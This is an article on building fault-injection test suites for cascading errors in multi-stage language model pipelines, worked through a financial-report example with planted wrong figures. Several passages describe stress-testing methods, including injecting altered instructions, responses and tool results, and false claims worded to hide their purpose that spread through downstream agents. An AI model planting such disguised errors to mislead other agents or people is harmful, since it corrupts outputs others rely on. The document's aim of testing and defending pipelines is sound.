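# Designing and validating test suites for cascading failures in multi-step language model pipelines

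## What a cascading failure is and why single-step tests miss it

Many applications use a pipeline, which calls a large language model several times for one job and uses the output of one call as the input to another. Each model call is a stage, and so is each turn of an agent, which is a model with tools, a memory or a standing role. A handoff passes the output of one stage to the next. In a cascading failure, an error enters at one stage, later stages carry it forward, and the final result is wrong or unusable. A test suite for such failures inserts known defects into a pipeline and measures what happens to them.

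### A wrong cost figure in a company report

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a four-stage pipeline that writes financial analysis from the filings of listed American companies. A researcher extracts figures from them, an analyst computes yearly changes and ratios, a writer turns these into a few hundred words of prose, and a reviewer checks the text for internal consistency. Only the researcher receives the filings, and each later stage works from the previous stage's text.

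In their example, the researcher reports that Boeing's cost of goods sold was $71.2 billion, when the true value is $63.1 billion. The analyst computes a rise of 8.3% over the year before. The writer describes "significant cost headwinds" and blames supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the analysis as well reasoned. If $71.2 billion is 8.3% above the previous year, the previous year's cost was about $65.7 billion, so on the example's own numbers the cost fell by about 4%. Correcting the cost in the finished report would still leave the wrong trend and an explanation for an increase that didn't happen.

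Suppose someone had tested the four stages one at a time. The researcher gets most figures right and passes. The analyst divides correctly, the writer reports the analyst's results faithfully, and the reviewer correctly finds the report internally consistent. Each of these three does what its input calls for, so it passes an ordinary test of its stage, even if the test happens to use the wrong figure as input. These tests don't show whether anything between the researcher and the reader would have stopped the $71.2 billion figure.

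Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, based on a review of 240 documented testing practices. Testers can describe the variation in a single model output statistically, but that variation behaves differently in a chain where each output becomes the next input. Outputs that are valid for individual components can also conflict when the components are combined.

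Scoring only the final report doesn't solve the problem either. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Local Errors to System Failures* that different patterns of adoption and correction can end in the same verdict on the final answer. A correct report may mean that the analyst noticed an implausible cost, or that the writer left the figure out to save space, which may not happen again with the next filing.

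The Boeing pipeline is a chain, the simplest topology (the pattern of which stages pass output to which). In a star, one coordinating stage assigns the work and collects the results, so an error there can reach every other stage. In a mesh, all the stages read one another's output. Yu and colleagues tested a sequential chain, a mesh, and four other arrangements: parallel voting, debate, a hierarchy, and feedback for a fixed number of rounds. With feedback, the reviewer might send the draft back to the writer, so they unroll the loop and count each call as a separate stage, in order of execution, to keep the meaning of "later stage" clear. The call that produces the writer's second draft is then a new stage, downstream of the reviewer's first comments.

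### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering, the study of how far people can justifiably rely on a computing system, distinguishes between failures, errors and faults. People use the three words almost interchangeably in everyday speech, but a test suite needs the distinction. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or presumed cause of the error.

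In the Boeing case, the fault is whatever made the researcher write the wrong number, perhaps a misread column in the filing. In a test, the fault is the tester's change to the researcher's output. The error is the $71.2 billion in the working text, and later the 8.3% computed from it. The failure occurs when the pipeline delivers a report that misstates Boeing's costs. Many errors never cause a failure, and Avižienis and colleagues give two sets of reasons. The system may contain redundancy, deliberate or accidental, that keeps the error from reaching the output. Or the incorrect part of the state may never matter, because nothing uses it or because something overwrites it.

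The definitions also apply to each component. A component that delivers a wrong result has failed, and its failure is an external fault for any component that relies on it, as the researcher's wrong figure is for the analyst. This describes propagation well, but it can make test reports confusing, because the same wrong number is a fault, an error or a failure depending on which component is being described. Reports are clearer if "fault" means only the original defect and later stages are said to "adopt" the error. A stage adopts an error if it states it as true or relies on it. An analyst who writes that $71.2 billion can't be right, and asks for the filing, has quoted the error without adopting it.

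In the same taxonomy, an error is detected if a message or signal indicates its presence, and latent if none does. The reviewer's approval leaves the Boeing error latent to the end. This makes the case a silent failure, in which the run fails without any stage signalling a problem.

### Five stages at 95 percent

People often explain the risk of long pipelines with a short calculation. Add a fifth stage to the example, say one that condenses the report into a summary. Suppose that each stage is right 95% of the time, that errors are independent, and that nothing ever repairs one. The chance that all five are right is

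$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$.

So almost a quarter of the reports contain an error, although every stage looks good by itself. With ten stages, the chance of an error-free report is about 60%, the case that *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) works through. *GraphFlow* (2026) makes the same calculation for clinical workflows. It uses an observed success rate of 97.08% for each call across a system boundary, and gets about 86% for five calls and 74% for ten. It adds that real rates can be better or worse than this, because retries and human fallback help and shared outages make calls fail together.

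The calculation is right as a warning and poor as a prediction. One reason is repair. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* extends the model with a check after each step and four rates: the check catches a share $c$ of true errors and repairs a share $r$ of those it catches; it also raises a false alarm on a share $f$ of correct steps, and a share $b$ of those false alarms ends with the correct step broken. If $p$ is the chance that the step was right to begin with, the chance that it is right after the check is

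$p' = p(1 - fb) + (1 - p)cr$.

With $p = 0.95$, $c = 0.6$, $r = 0.8$, $f = 0.05$ and $b = 0.2$, $p'$ is 0.9645, and the success rate over five stages rises from 77% without the check to 83% with it. Suppose the check instead flags more correct steps and breaks more of those it flags, with $f = 0.1$ and $b = 0.5$. It still catches and repairs as many errors, but $p'$ drops to 0.9265 and the five-stage success rate to 68%, which is worse than having no check. In general, the check helps only if $(1-p)cr$ is larger than $pfb$, and when stages are mostly right, there are many more correct steps to break than wrong ones to repair.

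Some errors disappear in real pipelines. When Singh and Pawar planted wrong figures and ran the stages without verification, 60.7% of the figures reached the final report. Some of the others may have been left out rather than corrected.

A second study, *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), is weaker evidence of repair than it appears. It ran 250 chains of three agents and scored each output for unsupported claims (lower is better). The average score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the third, while factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. But the average score for Llama-3-70B matches the third-position average to six decimal places, and the average for GPT-5.3 matches the first-position average just as closely. Apparently GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama-3-70B always went last. Some or all of the fall in the score may therefore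 come from the change of model, and the comparison can't separate that from correction.

The calculation also goes wrong because errors are not independent. With each stage's overall accuracy held at 95%, clustered errors raise the share of fully correct reports above 77%. If the errors of all five stages fall on the same 5% of filings, the other 95% of reports are free of error. The share falls below 77% only if errors tend to fall on different reports, and even if no report contains more than one, it falls only to 75%. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) correctly notes that when a model misreads a constraint early on, everything that depends on the constraint tends to fail together, but it suggests that this clustering can instead lower the chance of a fully correct output below the independent figure.

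When errors cluster, a second check is less useful. Suppose the analyst is wrong in 5% of cases and the reviewer misses one error in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, 0.5% of reports go out with an analyst's error in them. If the reviewer runs on the same model and misses six in ten of the errors that model tends to make, the share rises to 3%. Avižienis and colleagues use the term "common-mode failures" for failures caused by similar errors, which are a persistent concern in any system that relies on redundancy.

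There is decent evidence that language models share their mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares errors on questions that ask for a rough numerical estimate. Across four data sets, the errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.73 to 0.91, and the errors in answers from two different models correlated at 0.37 to 0.60. These were small models on one peculiar kind of question, so the exact values won't carry over to a pipeline that writes reports. But using a different model as the reviewer probably makes its errors only partly independent. The problem may not go away as models improve, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors were substantially more correlated among models that were individually accurate, as well as among those with the same developer or base architecture.

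Stages can share a context as well as a model. In Yu and colleagues' question-answering experiments, giving the same false information to every agent that read the common input lowered mean accuracy across the six workflows by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. Giving it to only one agent lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 points. When every stage receives the false information, none has a clean copy to compare it with. An error in the context can also cause new ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more mistakes on later turns when the conversation already contained their own mistakes, and that larger models were no better. Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect. Such reasoning may prevent careless mistakes, but it wouldn't correct the Boeing report, because an analyst without the filing has only the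 $71.2 billion figure to work with.

Single-stage tests don't usually measure how often a stage passes on an error it receives. They normally supply correct input, so a 95% score describes a stage whose predecessors made no mistakes. Two versions of the four-stage pipeline could have identical scores on clean input, with a researcher that is wrong in 5% of cases. In one version, each of the three later stages passes on 90% of the errors it receives, and in the other, 50%. If an error that drops out never returns, the researcher's mistakes reach the final report in 3.6% of runs in the first version and 0.6% in the second. The stage scores would not show this sixfold difference.

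### Where the subject comes from

Cascading failures are older than large language models. Earlier language-processing systems ran in fixed steps: one program split a text into words, another labelled the parts of speech, a third parsed the grammar, and others extracted names or relations. A wrong label early on caused errors in later steps, which researchers called error propagation. Those programs mostly exchanged labels and trees in a fixed format, whereas the stages of a language model pipeline usually exchange free prose. A later stage can correct an error in that prose, but it can also rephrase the error so that it is hard to recognise.

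The testing method, fault injection, comes from computer engineering. Testers deliberately cause a failure condition so that they can control and repeat it. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) outlines the method's history in distributed systems, from network emulators that lose, delay, duplicate or corrupt real traffic to chaos engineering, which injects controlled faults into production systems. It is one of several papers that now apply the method to agents and the messages between them.

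Security practitioners came to the subject separately. OWASP (2025), a software security non-profit, published a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* on December 9, 2025, whose eighth entry, ASI08, is "Cascading Failures". In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the project's leaders, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), illustrate the entry with false signals that passed through automated pipelines "with escalating impact". According to the trade publication SC World, the symptoms in the OWASP document include rapid propagation, spread from one customer's systems to another's, and feedback loops that repeat unsafe actions. These symptoms go beyond a wrong final report, so a test suite built around final reports covers only part of what OWASP describes.

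In the literature, "LLM cascade" also refers to an unrelated technique for saving money. Each query goes to a cheap model first, and the system sends only those that seem too hard for it to a larger model.

### The parts of a test suite

A suite that measures cascading failures has seven parts, and the Boeing pipeline needs all of them.

| Part | What it is in the filings example |
| --- | --- |
| Tasks | Questions about company filings whose correct figures the tester knows |
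| Pipelines | The four stages with their models, prompts and topology, and any variants under comparison |
| Faults | The alteration of a figure in the researcher's output, with its size and place on record |
| Clean runs | The same question through the same configuration, with the researcher's output left alone |
| Detectors | Whatever decides if the analyst, writer or reviewer adopted the figure: an exact match, a classifier, a model acting as judge, or a person |
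| Scoring rules | What counts as a failed report, including the treatment of a run that stops and delivers nothing |
| Analysis plan | The comparisons, the number of runs and the handling of broken runs, all fixed before the results are in |

The test needs clean runs, in which no error is planted, because the pipeline also makes mistakes on its own. The researcher step misreads some filings, and the writer step sometimes invents a cause for a correct figure. Without clean runs, the tester would attribute all of these mistakes to the planted error. Clean runs are still the easiest part to leave out, because they cost as much as the other runs and contain no planted fault to study.

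## Setting up the tasks, the pipelines and the paired runs

Before choosing tasks, a tester should write down the claim the results have to support. A team that runs the filings pipeline might ask whether a star would deliver fewer wrong reports than the current chain, how often readers will get a wrong report, or how much a check on the researcher's figures would help. One set of runs is rarely enough to answer all three questions.

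### What each claim needs

Ranking pipelines requires the same tasks, the same faults and comparable injection points in each one. Realistic fault frequencies matter less, since every pipeline receives the same faults. But a claim that one architecture is more robust than another also requires tests with several models. The paper on AgentChaos, an open tool that alters the replies a program gets from a model provider, reports that agent systems keep the same robustness ranking with four different models. But the ranking changes in its own results on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. MapCoder, a pipeline of planner, coder and debugger, loses the most with every model, between 46 and 49 percentage points, but the order of the other three systems varies. Among those three, the debate system MAD loses the most and EvoMAC the least with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the reverse is true with GPT-5.2.

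The rate at which a pipeline fails in use is harder to estimate. It takes tasks from the real workload and some idea of how often the fault occurs, because injection gives only the chance of failure once the fault is there. Suppose 10% of reports fail when the researcher's figures are right, 60% fail when one is wrong, and one is wrong in 2% of runs. The overall rate is then

$0.98 \times 0.10 + 0.02 \times 0.60 = 0.11$,

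and the wrong figures account for only one percentage point of it. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) takes its mix of faults from incidents in 1,774 code repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. That is a reasonable basis for how common one kind of fault is relative to another. It can't supply the 2%, though, because incident records leave out the calls that went well.

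To estimate what a defence changes, the tester needs runs with and without the defence, in each case with and without the fault. Defended runs without a fault show any harm the defence does, such as rejecting correct figures. Everything else should stay the same. Singh and Pawar compared a check after the last stage with identical checks after every stage. The checks between stages also passed corrections to the next stage, while the final check could only flag an error, so the runs differed in more than placement, which the paper describes as the only variable. Planted errors survived in 58.4% of cases with the final check and in 16.2% with checks after every stage, and some of that difference may come from the corrections. A final check that sent the report back to the writer would have separated the effect of placement from the effect of correction.

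Some claims need runs that the tester can't arrange in advance. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-service agents that change airline bookings and retail orders. One of its faults cancels a change to a reservation while the tool still reports success. In 101 of the main runs, the agent relied on the false report. It had already seen the unchanged reservation in 17 of those runs, saw it only afterwards in 27, and never looked in 57. All 101 runs show that the error spread, but only the 17 can support a claim that agents disregard evidence they have already seen. In the filings pipeline, no number of runs would support that claim, because the later stages never see the filings.

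### Synthetic, document and realistic tasks

The simplest tasks are synthetic chains, in which each stage performs a known operation on the previous stage's result. The tester can compute every intermediate value, generate thousands of tasks and make the chain as long as the budget allows. The weakness is that the task design forces errors to spread. *OrchestraBench* (2026) measures the cascade radius, the number of later stages that an error corrupts, on such a chain and describes the result as partly structural. If ten stages each multiply the number they receive, a wrong number from stage 2 corrupts the eight stages that follow unless one of them flags it, so the radius mostly measures the length of the chain.

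The stored solutions to synthetic tasks can also be wrong. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) used simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools and found that the stored solution contradicted the question in 360 of 945 checkable tasks. In many cases, the program that generated the tasks had drawn a new random value for the solution instead of reusing the one in the question. Agents scored 27.5% against the stored solutions and 46.8% against solutions that Gurram derived from the questions. Anyone who builds synthetic tasks should solve a sample by hand.

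Document tasks have real text and known numbers. Singh and Pawar started from FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about company filings with expert answers, and dropped ten whose answers contained no number to alter. They had a model turn the rest into longer assignments of the kind an analyst might get. In such tasks, a writer may round a figure, restate it as a trend or leave it out, as happens in ordinary prose. Only numeric errors are easy to check, however, and the same number can be written in many ways. About 3% of the planted figures could not be matched even in the text that contained them, because the log and the text used different formats, such as 71200 and $71.2B. If the companies are well known, the model at a later stage may also have memorized the true figure from its training data. Using filings with altered company names and amounts would avoid this.

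Realistic tasks involve websites, code or office work. *When Messages Go Wrong* draws on WebArena (shopping, site administration and a Reddit-like forum), SWE-bench (bugs in software repositories) and TheAgentCompany (office work). Stages in these tasks have tools, so they can check something again and recover an observation that a fault destroyed. Stages in most synthetic chains can't do this, and neither can those after the first stage of the filings pipeline. However, realistic tasks run slowly, their correct intermediate results are hard to establish, and pipelines often fail on them even when no fault has been injected.

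He and colleagues deal with those natural failures by injecting a fault into a task only after the same agent has solved it without one. This makes later failures easier to attribute, but each agent ends up with its own set of tasks, perhaps with the hard ones missing. The five agents in the study each solved between 18 and 22 of 30 retail cases. To rank the agents, the tester should also compare them on the tasks that all of them solved, as He and colleagues did in a sensitivity check.

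Natural failures also occur outside realistic tasks. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) found that pipelines lost up to 40.5 percentage points of accuracy at handoffs between stages, with the model, stages, prompts and length limits fixed. The main cause is that later stages don't see the original problem. Changing only the wording of one stage's instruction raised the loss from 4.5 to 36.5 points. Improving a prompt halfway through the experiment may therefore change the results more than the fault does.

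For the filings pipeline, document tasks are the obvious main set. A couple of dozen synthetic chains are still worth running first, because they quickly expose a broken interceptor. Realistic tasks belong in the main set if the product uses tools or can revisit its sources.

### Making sure the answer depends on the altered value

Suppose a test replaces Boeing's true cost of goods sold, $63.1 billion, with a planted figure of $71.2 billion. If the question is whether the cost exceeded $50 billion, the answer is yes with either figure, so the test cannot reveal a cascading failure. If the question is whether the cost rose or fell from about $65.7 billion the year before, the planted figure changes the answer from "fell" to "rose", so a cascading failure can show up in the final answer.

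The simplest test is to calculate the right answer twice, once with the true value and once with the planted one, and keep the task only if the two answers differ by more than the scorer's tolerance. For tasks without a formula, the tester can read the logs of clean runs and look for what He and colleagues call dependent use: a message, tool call or handoff whose content depends on the fact in question or on something derived from it. Merely looking the fact up doesn't count. Selecting a task this way doesn't guarantee that the agent will use the planted value in every run. He and colleagues found that in 5 of 96 retail runs with an altered order item, the agent never used the item's details. They report such runs separately.

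Faults need to be checked as carefully as tasks. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) sometimes redirect a tool call to the wrong tool. They require the wrong tool to behave differently from the right one, because otherwise the log would record a fault that changed nothing.

Testers can also delete the value from the handoff in a few runs. If the reports are as good as before, the pipeline gets the value from somewhere else, perhaps a second branch, a tool or the model's memory. This is not a reason to drop the task, because a second source may be why one pipeline is sturdier than another. Testers should use the reference calculation to decide whether to keep a task, and they should decide before any faulted run, because dropping tasks on which the pipeline withstood the fault would exclude the resistance that the suite is meant to measure.

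### Injecting a fault step by step

The first step is to choose a handoff. *When Messages Go Wrong* distinguishes four types: the initial task assignment, requests for action, observations returned by tools or websites, and evidence sent to a verifying or deciding stage. The study excludes the first because a lost assignment can stop the pipeline before any collaboration begins. Richard and colleagues suggest using Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard-analysis method, to sketch which component controls which, then picking injection points from the sketch. In the filings pipeline, the natural choice is the handoff from researcher to analyst, since every later stage builds on it.

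The tester has to make the change after the sender has finished writing and before the receiver reads the message. If the tester alters a figure while the researcher is still working, the researcher may go back to the filing and correct it, and the run would no longer measure how the receiver handles the error.

The tester then alters the researcher's output. Singh and Pawar use a short script that finds a number in the text and changes dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points, so the tester knows exactly what changed. Richard and colleagues describe creating faults either by altering a correct output from a clean run or by replaying a failure from an earlier trial. If the researcher states the cost in both a table and a sentence, the tester must decide whether to change both. Changing only one leaves a contradiction that the analyst could notice, which makes it a different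 and probably milder fault. The wording of a fault also affects how much damage it does. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), a plainly worded false claim had almost no effect in most settings, but the same kind of claim corrupted far more final results when it was worded to suit the sender's role and hide its purpose.

The log should keep each message both as the sender wrote it and as the receiver got it. In Gurram's experiment, software changed one argument of the agent's first tool call, say from London to Manchester, and the log recorded both versions. Of the 286 cases in which a right answer became wrong, 157 ended with a wrong argument that the agent never repaired. In 152 of those 157, the arguments the agent had written were correct. Without both versions, nobody could have told these cases from the agent's own mistakes.

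The tester then confirms that the fault was injected. Zhang and colleagues do this with an automated audit that compares each faulted run with the clean run of the same input. For a loop fault, the audit looks for at least three identical tool calls. When the expected sign was missing, they repaired the injection mechanism instead of discarding the case. Some faults leave no clear sign even when they work. When Zhang and colleagues delayed messages between agents by about 15 seconds, the measured time ranged from 3 seconds shorter to 26 seconds longer than in the clean run, because it also included the receiving agent's own work. For such a fault, a record made at the injection point is better evidence than anything inferred from the total time.

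The tester then follows the altered information downstream. *When Messages Go Wrong* separately records what the receiver got, whether a later stage's state or behaviour changed as a result, and whether the task succeeded. In 1,457 runs the fault caused a recorded change downstream but the task still succeeded, so none of these records can replace another.

### Prompts, responses, messages and tool results

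A tester has at least four ways to make the analyst receive $71.2 billion instead of the researcher's $63.1 billion, and they differ in what the researcher's conversation history contains afterwards.

| Method | What the tester does | What the researcher's history then contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | Instructs the researcher to overstate a cost | The instruction and a wrong figure of the researcher's own making |
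| Model response | Rewrites the model's reply before the researcher's program receives it | The wrong figure, as if the model had written it |
| Message | Rewrites the text on its way to the analyst | The correct figure |
| Tool result | Rewrites the passage that a search of the filing returns | A wrong passage and a figure faithfully copied from it |

The history matters when anyone can ask the researcher a question. If the analyst doubts the cost and asks for confirmation, a researcher with the correct figure in its history can correct the error, but one whose source passage is wrong will probably confirm it. This difference would not appear in a chain without feedback, because the analyst could not ask.

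Prompt injection produces errors that fit their surroundings, because the model writes them itself. However, the tester gives up control over the exact error, and the new instruction may affect everything else the stage does. *Aegis* (2025) alters both prompts and responses to turn successful runs into failed ones, and it produced 9,533 labelled examples for research on locating errors. It instructs the model that creates the faults to make the task fail. This suits a collection of failures, but the examples can't be used to estimate how often an error leads to failure, because the errors were chosen to cause it.

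Response injection is the easiest to install. AgentChaos replaces part of the software that sends requests to the model provider, so the agent's own code doesn't change. It offers 65 ready-made faults, and a fault can occur once, on every call, on 30% of calls or on the first three. These faults need to be checked for realism, though. In the sample log on the AgentChaos package page, an injected server error reaches the agent as a line of text in the model's reply. If the agent receives nothing else, the test bypasses the automatic retry that a real server error would normally trigger.

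Message injection isolates the handoff, and *When Messages Go Wrong* uses this method. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents an open tool for it called llmmas-otel. The tool builds on OpenTelemetry, a standard for recording what a program does, and can inject faults when an agent sends or receives a message, calls a tool or calls a model. Its log holds a preview of each message and a hash, a short code that changes if the text changes. Comparing hashes shows whether two messages differ but not how, so the tester should also turn on the optional full message records. The tool comes with three message faults: delay, loss and truncation. To swap one plausible figure for another, a tester has to add a new action, which the design allows. The tool doesn't yet compare a faulted run with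 its clean run automatically.

Tool results are the natural place to inject faults in outside data. *AgentCheck* (2026) and *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* both place software between the agent and its tools to alter the results. The second also tags the responses it alters, which is a sensible precaution, but the tester should make sure the tag never reaches the model. Gurram's method instead changes the query sent to the tool, so that the tool returns a correct answer about the wrong city.

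*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) combines altered prompts, rewritten responses and changed message routes in one framework. This gives wide coverage but makes it hard to compare faults introduced by different methods. There is good evidence that the position of a text in the conversation changes its effect. In *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026), models acted differently depending on where they received the same guidance about a failed tool call, for example inside the tool's message or in a new user turn. When the failed call was removed from the history, Llama models especially were bad at stopping when they should have. Keeping the call in the history and adding a user turn avoided this problem. Moving a planted error from a tool message to a user message therefore changes the fault, even if the wording stays the same.

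### The clean run as a control

A clean run should pass through the same interceptor as its paired faulted run, but with the interceptor passing the message on unchanged (the identity operation). An interceptor can have side effects, such as lost formatting or a slight delay, and if only faulted runs pass through it, those side effects look like effects of the fault. *When Messages Go Wrong* uses identity operations throughout, and AgentChaos has a setting that records a run without injecting anything. Running a few tasks without the interceptor is also worthwhile. Woo and colleagues made a similar check and found that requests without a failed tool call were byte-for-byte identical with and without their software.

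The runs must also start from matching environments. He et al. reset the environment to the same state before every run, so an order changed in one run is back to its original state in the next. In Gurram's setup, by contrast, concurrent sessions shared a simulated calendar, so one session's appointments could affect another's.

Fixing a random seed does not guarantee that a pipeline's runs will be repeatable. Singh and Pawar fixed the seed of the script that picks and shifts the figures, but the agents ran at a temperature of 0.3, which leaves some randomness in their choice of words. The researcher agent could write different text in a second run, and the same script might then alter a different figure. Runs can vary even at temperature zero. Gurram reports that two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini at that setting differed on about 15% of the verdicts.

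Clean runs let the tester see this variation and subtract it. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, Gurram found 286 pairs that were wrong only with the fault and 47 that were wrong only without it. A wrong tool argument should rarely help, so chance probably explains most of the 47 and a similar number of the 286. The estimated effect is the difference between the two counts, which is 239 pairs, or 22 percentage points.

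A tester who looks only at tasks that succeeded in the clean run loses this protection. Suppose a pipeline solves every task with a probability of 80%, and the fault does nothing. Among the pairs with a successful clean run, 20% of the faulted runs will still fail, so the harmless fault appears to cause a 20% loss. The tester can correct for this by doing a second clean run of each task and making the same calculation with it in place of the faulted run.

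Seyedghorban and colleagues' test of llmmas-otel shows how large the variation can be. They ran 30 programming tasks five times per condition on ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together, and delayed a single message by one second. The mean increase in run time was 59 seconds, and the median increase was 6.6 seconds. They interpret this as the small delay cascading through the system, but it may also reflect ordinary variation between runs. ChatDev's agents talk for as long as the work seems to require, and one more round of discussion could add many seconds. They don't report how much the fault-free runs differed from one another, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

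A tester can remove much of the variation by starting both runs from the same point. The tester runs the researcher once, saves its output, and runs the remaining stages with the original text and then with the altered text. This also avoids running the first stage twice. Woo and colleagues go further and use software that always produces the same words from the same input, so any difference in the model's next action must come from the change they made. As they point out, their comparison doesn't test sampled output, which many deployed systems use. Repeating a deterministic run also adds no information, so the tester needs more tasks instead.

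The log for every run should list the settings that could differ between runs without anyone noticing. The files behind *The Decomposition Tax* are a good example. They record the pipeline, model, task, seed, sampling settings, token budget and a checksum of the task set, and for later runs also the graphics processor.

### The design of *When Messages Go Wrong*

*When Messages Go Wrong* uses 100 tasks from five domains. Three pipelines, all built with the agent framework AutoGen, run each task. In the Sequential pipeline, a planner instructs a worker, whose evidence goes to a verifier and then to a deciding agent. Flat adds a direct branch from the worker to the deciding agent. In Hierarchical, a supervisor delegates the task and judges the evidence that comes back. The pipelines run with DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. Because providers and servers differ along with the models,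 the paper calls these three model configurations and doesn't attribute differences between them to model size.

Every combination runs under seven conditions: one clean, one in which a request for action gets lost, and five faults at the evidence handoff (a partial message, a corrupted one, an outdated one, a missed deadline and a lost message). With three repetitions, the main matrix has

$100 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 7 = 18{,}900$ runs,

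of which 2,700 are clean and 16,200 have a scheduled fault. A second matrix compares handoffs, and it reuses 10,800 of these runs, so it needed only 5,400 new ones. Defences have their own study of 1,098 runs. One of its faults, the outdated message, caused no failures in the tasks chosen for that study, which left the defences nothing to prevent.

The matching supports comparisons between the three pipelines under these faults, but not a general ranking. Across all the applied faults with known outcomes, Flat succeeded in 53.0% of runs and the other two in about 3%. But five of the six faults occur at the evidence handoff, and Flat's extra branch carries a copy of the evidence from before the interception. When the fault occurred earlier, Flat's advantage was below one percentage point. In a small follow-up where the corruption reached every evidence path, Flat failed in all 18 runs. So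 the 53% depends heavily on where the faults occur, and a suite with more faults at the request stage would show a smaller gap.

Topology names aren't used consistently between studies, either. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* finds a hierarchical structure the most resilient of three, with a performance drop of 5.5%, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for the others. In that hierarchy, the two lower agents talk to each other, and the faults are mistakes in the agents' own answers. Researchers who publish a ranking should state what each agent passes to which others, and which of those paths the fault can reach.

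### Faults that never arrive

Of the 16,200 scheduled faults, 15,882 reached their target. The other 318 were never applied because the run ended before the target message existed. The study logs these runs but excludes them from its estimates of the faults' effects, since no fault occurred in them. Leaving them out of the log would hide a possible bias, because the runs that reach the evidence handoff are the ones that went well up to that point. A fair comparison therefore uses clean runs that reached the same handoff.

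The missing runs can't bias the overall failure rate much here. About 80.2% of the applied faults ended in task failure. The rate over every scheduled fault would be 80.6% if all 318 missing runs had failed and 78.6% if all had succeeded. The number of missing runs should still appear separately for each pipeline and model, because 318 missing runs in one cell of the design could bias that cell's rate much more than 318 spread over all the cells would.

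In Gurram's experiment, most of the injected faults did not take effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash had an error rate of 94.9% without the wrong argument and 95.4% with it, but the surrounding software executed no tool call in 165 of the model's 175 injected runs. The model usually wrote the call and a final answer in the same response, and the software accepted the answer without executing the call. An earlier version of the analysis had mistakenly credited the model with rejecting 95% of the injections. Over all seven models, the fault raised the error rate by 22 points. The rise was 44.7 points in the 376 pairs in which the injected run executed its tool calls without an error, but the choice of pairs depends on what happened after the injection, so this figure describes those runs and does not estimate the effect on all tasks.

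## Choosing which faults and attacks to cover

Altering one cost figure can show that the filings pipeline is vulnerable, but it reveals little about how the pipeline handles an outdated figure, a false line in the filing itself, or an error that enters at the writer. A tester who picks faults one by one tends to end up with many versions of the same fault. A coverage table helps prevent this by listing the dimensions on which faults differ, with a few levels of each, so that gaps are visible before any run starts.

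### The coverage table

For the filings pipeline, the dimensions could be these:

| Dimension | Levels | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fault type | Wrong amount, outdated amount, another company's amount, invented explanation, false instruction about method | 5 |
| Place of entry | Shared filing text, researcher's output, analyst's output, writer's output | 4 |
| Topology | Chain, star, mesh | 3 |
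| Severity | Changes one figure in the correct answer, reverses a trend, reverses the conclusion | 3 |
| Framing | Plain, authoritative, urgent | 3 |

Severity here is the effect on the correct answer, taken from the reference calculation, not the size of the numerical change.

The full table has $5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 540$ cells. With 20 tasks and three repetitions per cell, that makes 32,400 faulted runs. A pairwise design, a common shortcut in software testing, keeps just enough cells for every two levels of different dimensions to occur together at least once. Fault type and place of entry alone form 20 pairs, so no pairwise design can have fewer than 20 cells. In this case 20 are enough:

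| | Filing text | Researcher | Analyst | Writer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong amount | chain, figure, plain | star, trend, authoritative | mesh, conclusion, urgent | star, figure, plain |
| Outdated amount | star, conclusion, plain | mesh, figure, authoritative | chain, trend, urgent | chain, figure, urgent |
| Another company's amount | mesh, trend, plain | chain, conclusion, authoritative | star, figure, urgent | mesh, conclusion, authoritative |
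| Invented explanation | chain, trend, authoritative | star, conclusion, urgent | mesh, figure, plain | star, trend, plain |
| False instruction | mesh, trend, urgent | chain, conclusion, plain | star, figure, authoritative | chain, figure, authoritative |

This design needs 1,200 faulted runs, plus 180 clean runs for the three topologies. If a pair of levels, such as urgent framing in a mesh, reliably causes failure, at least one cell will expose it.

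The design can miss failures that need three conditions at once. The five dimensions have 450 possible three-way combinations. Each cell contains ten of them, so 20 cells cover at most 200 and leave out at least 250. The Boeing case is left out because it needs a wrong amount in the researcher's output in a chain, and the grid includes that fault only in a star. The design also can't isolate the cause of a failure. The wrong amount appears in the researcher's output in only one cell, so if the report is spoiled there, the cause may be the star, the authoritative framing or the reversed trend. A pairwise design is therefore good for finding failures but not for ranking pipelines or estimating failure rates.

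Three-way effects do occur. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, the Flat pipeline has an extra branch for evidence. After the main evidence message was lost, the pipeline succeeded in 92.7% to 100% of matched runs on the Reddit-like forum and 0% to 53.3% on shopping tasks, depending on the model. The value of the branch thus depends on the combination of topology, fault location and task type. A pairwise design might test Flat with the lost evidence only on a shopping task, and so miss how well the branch works on the forum.

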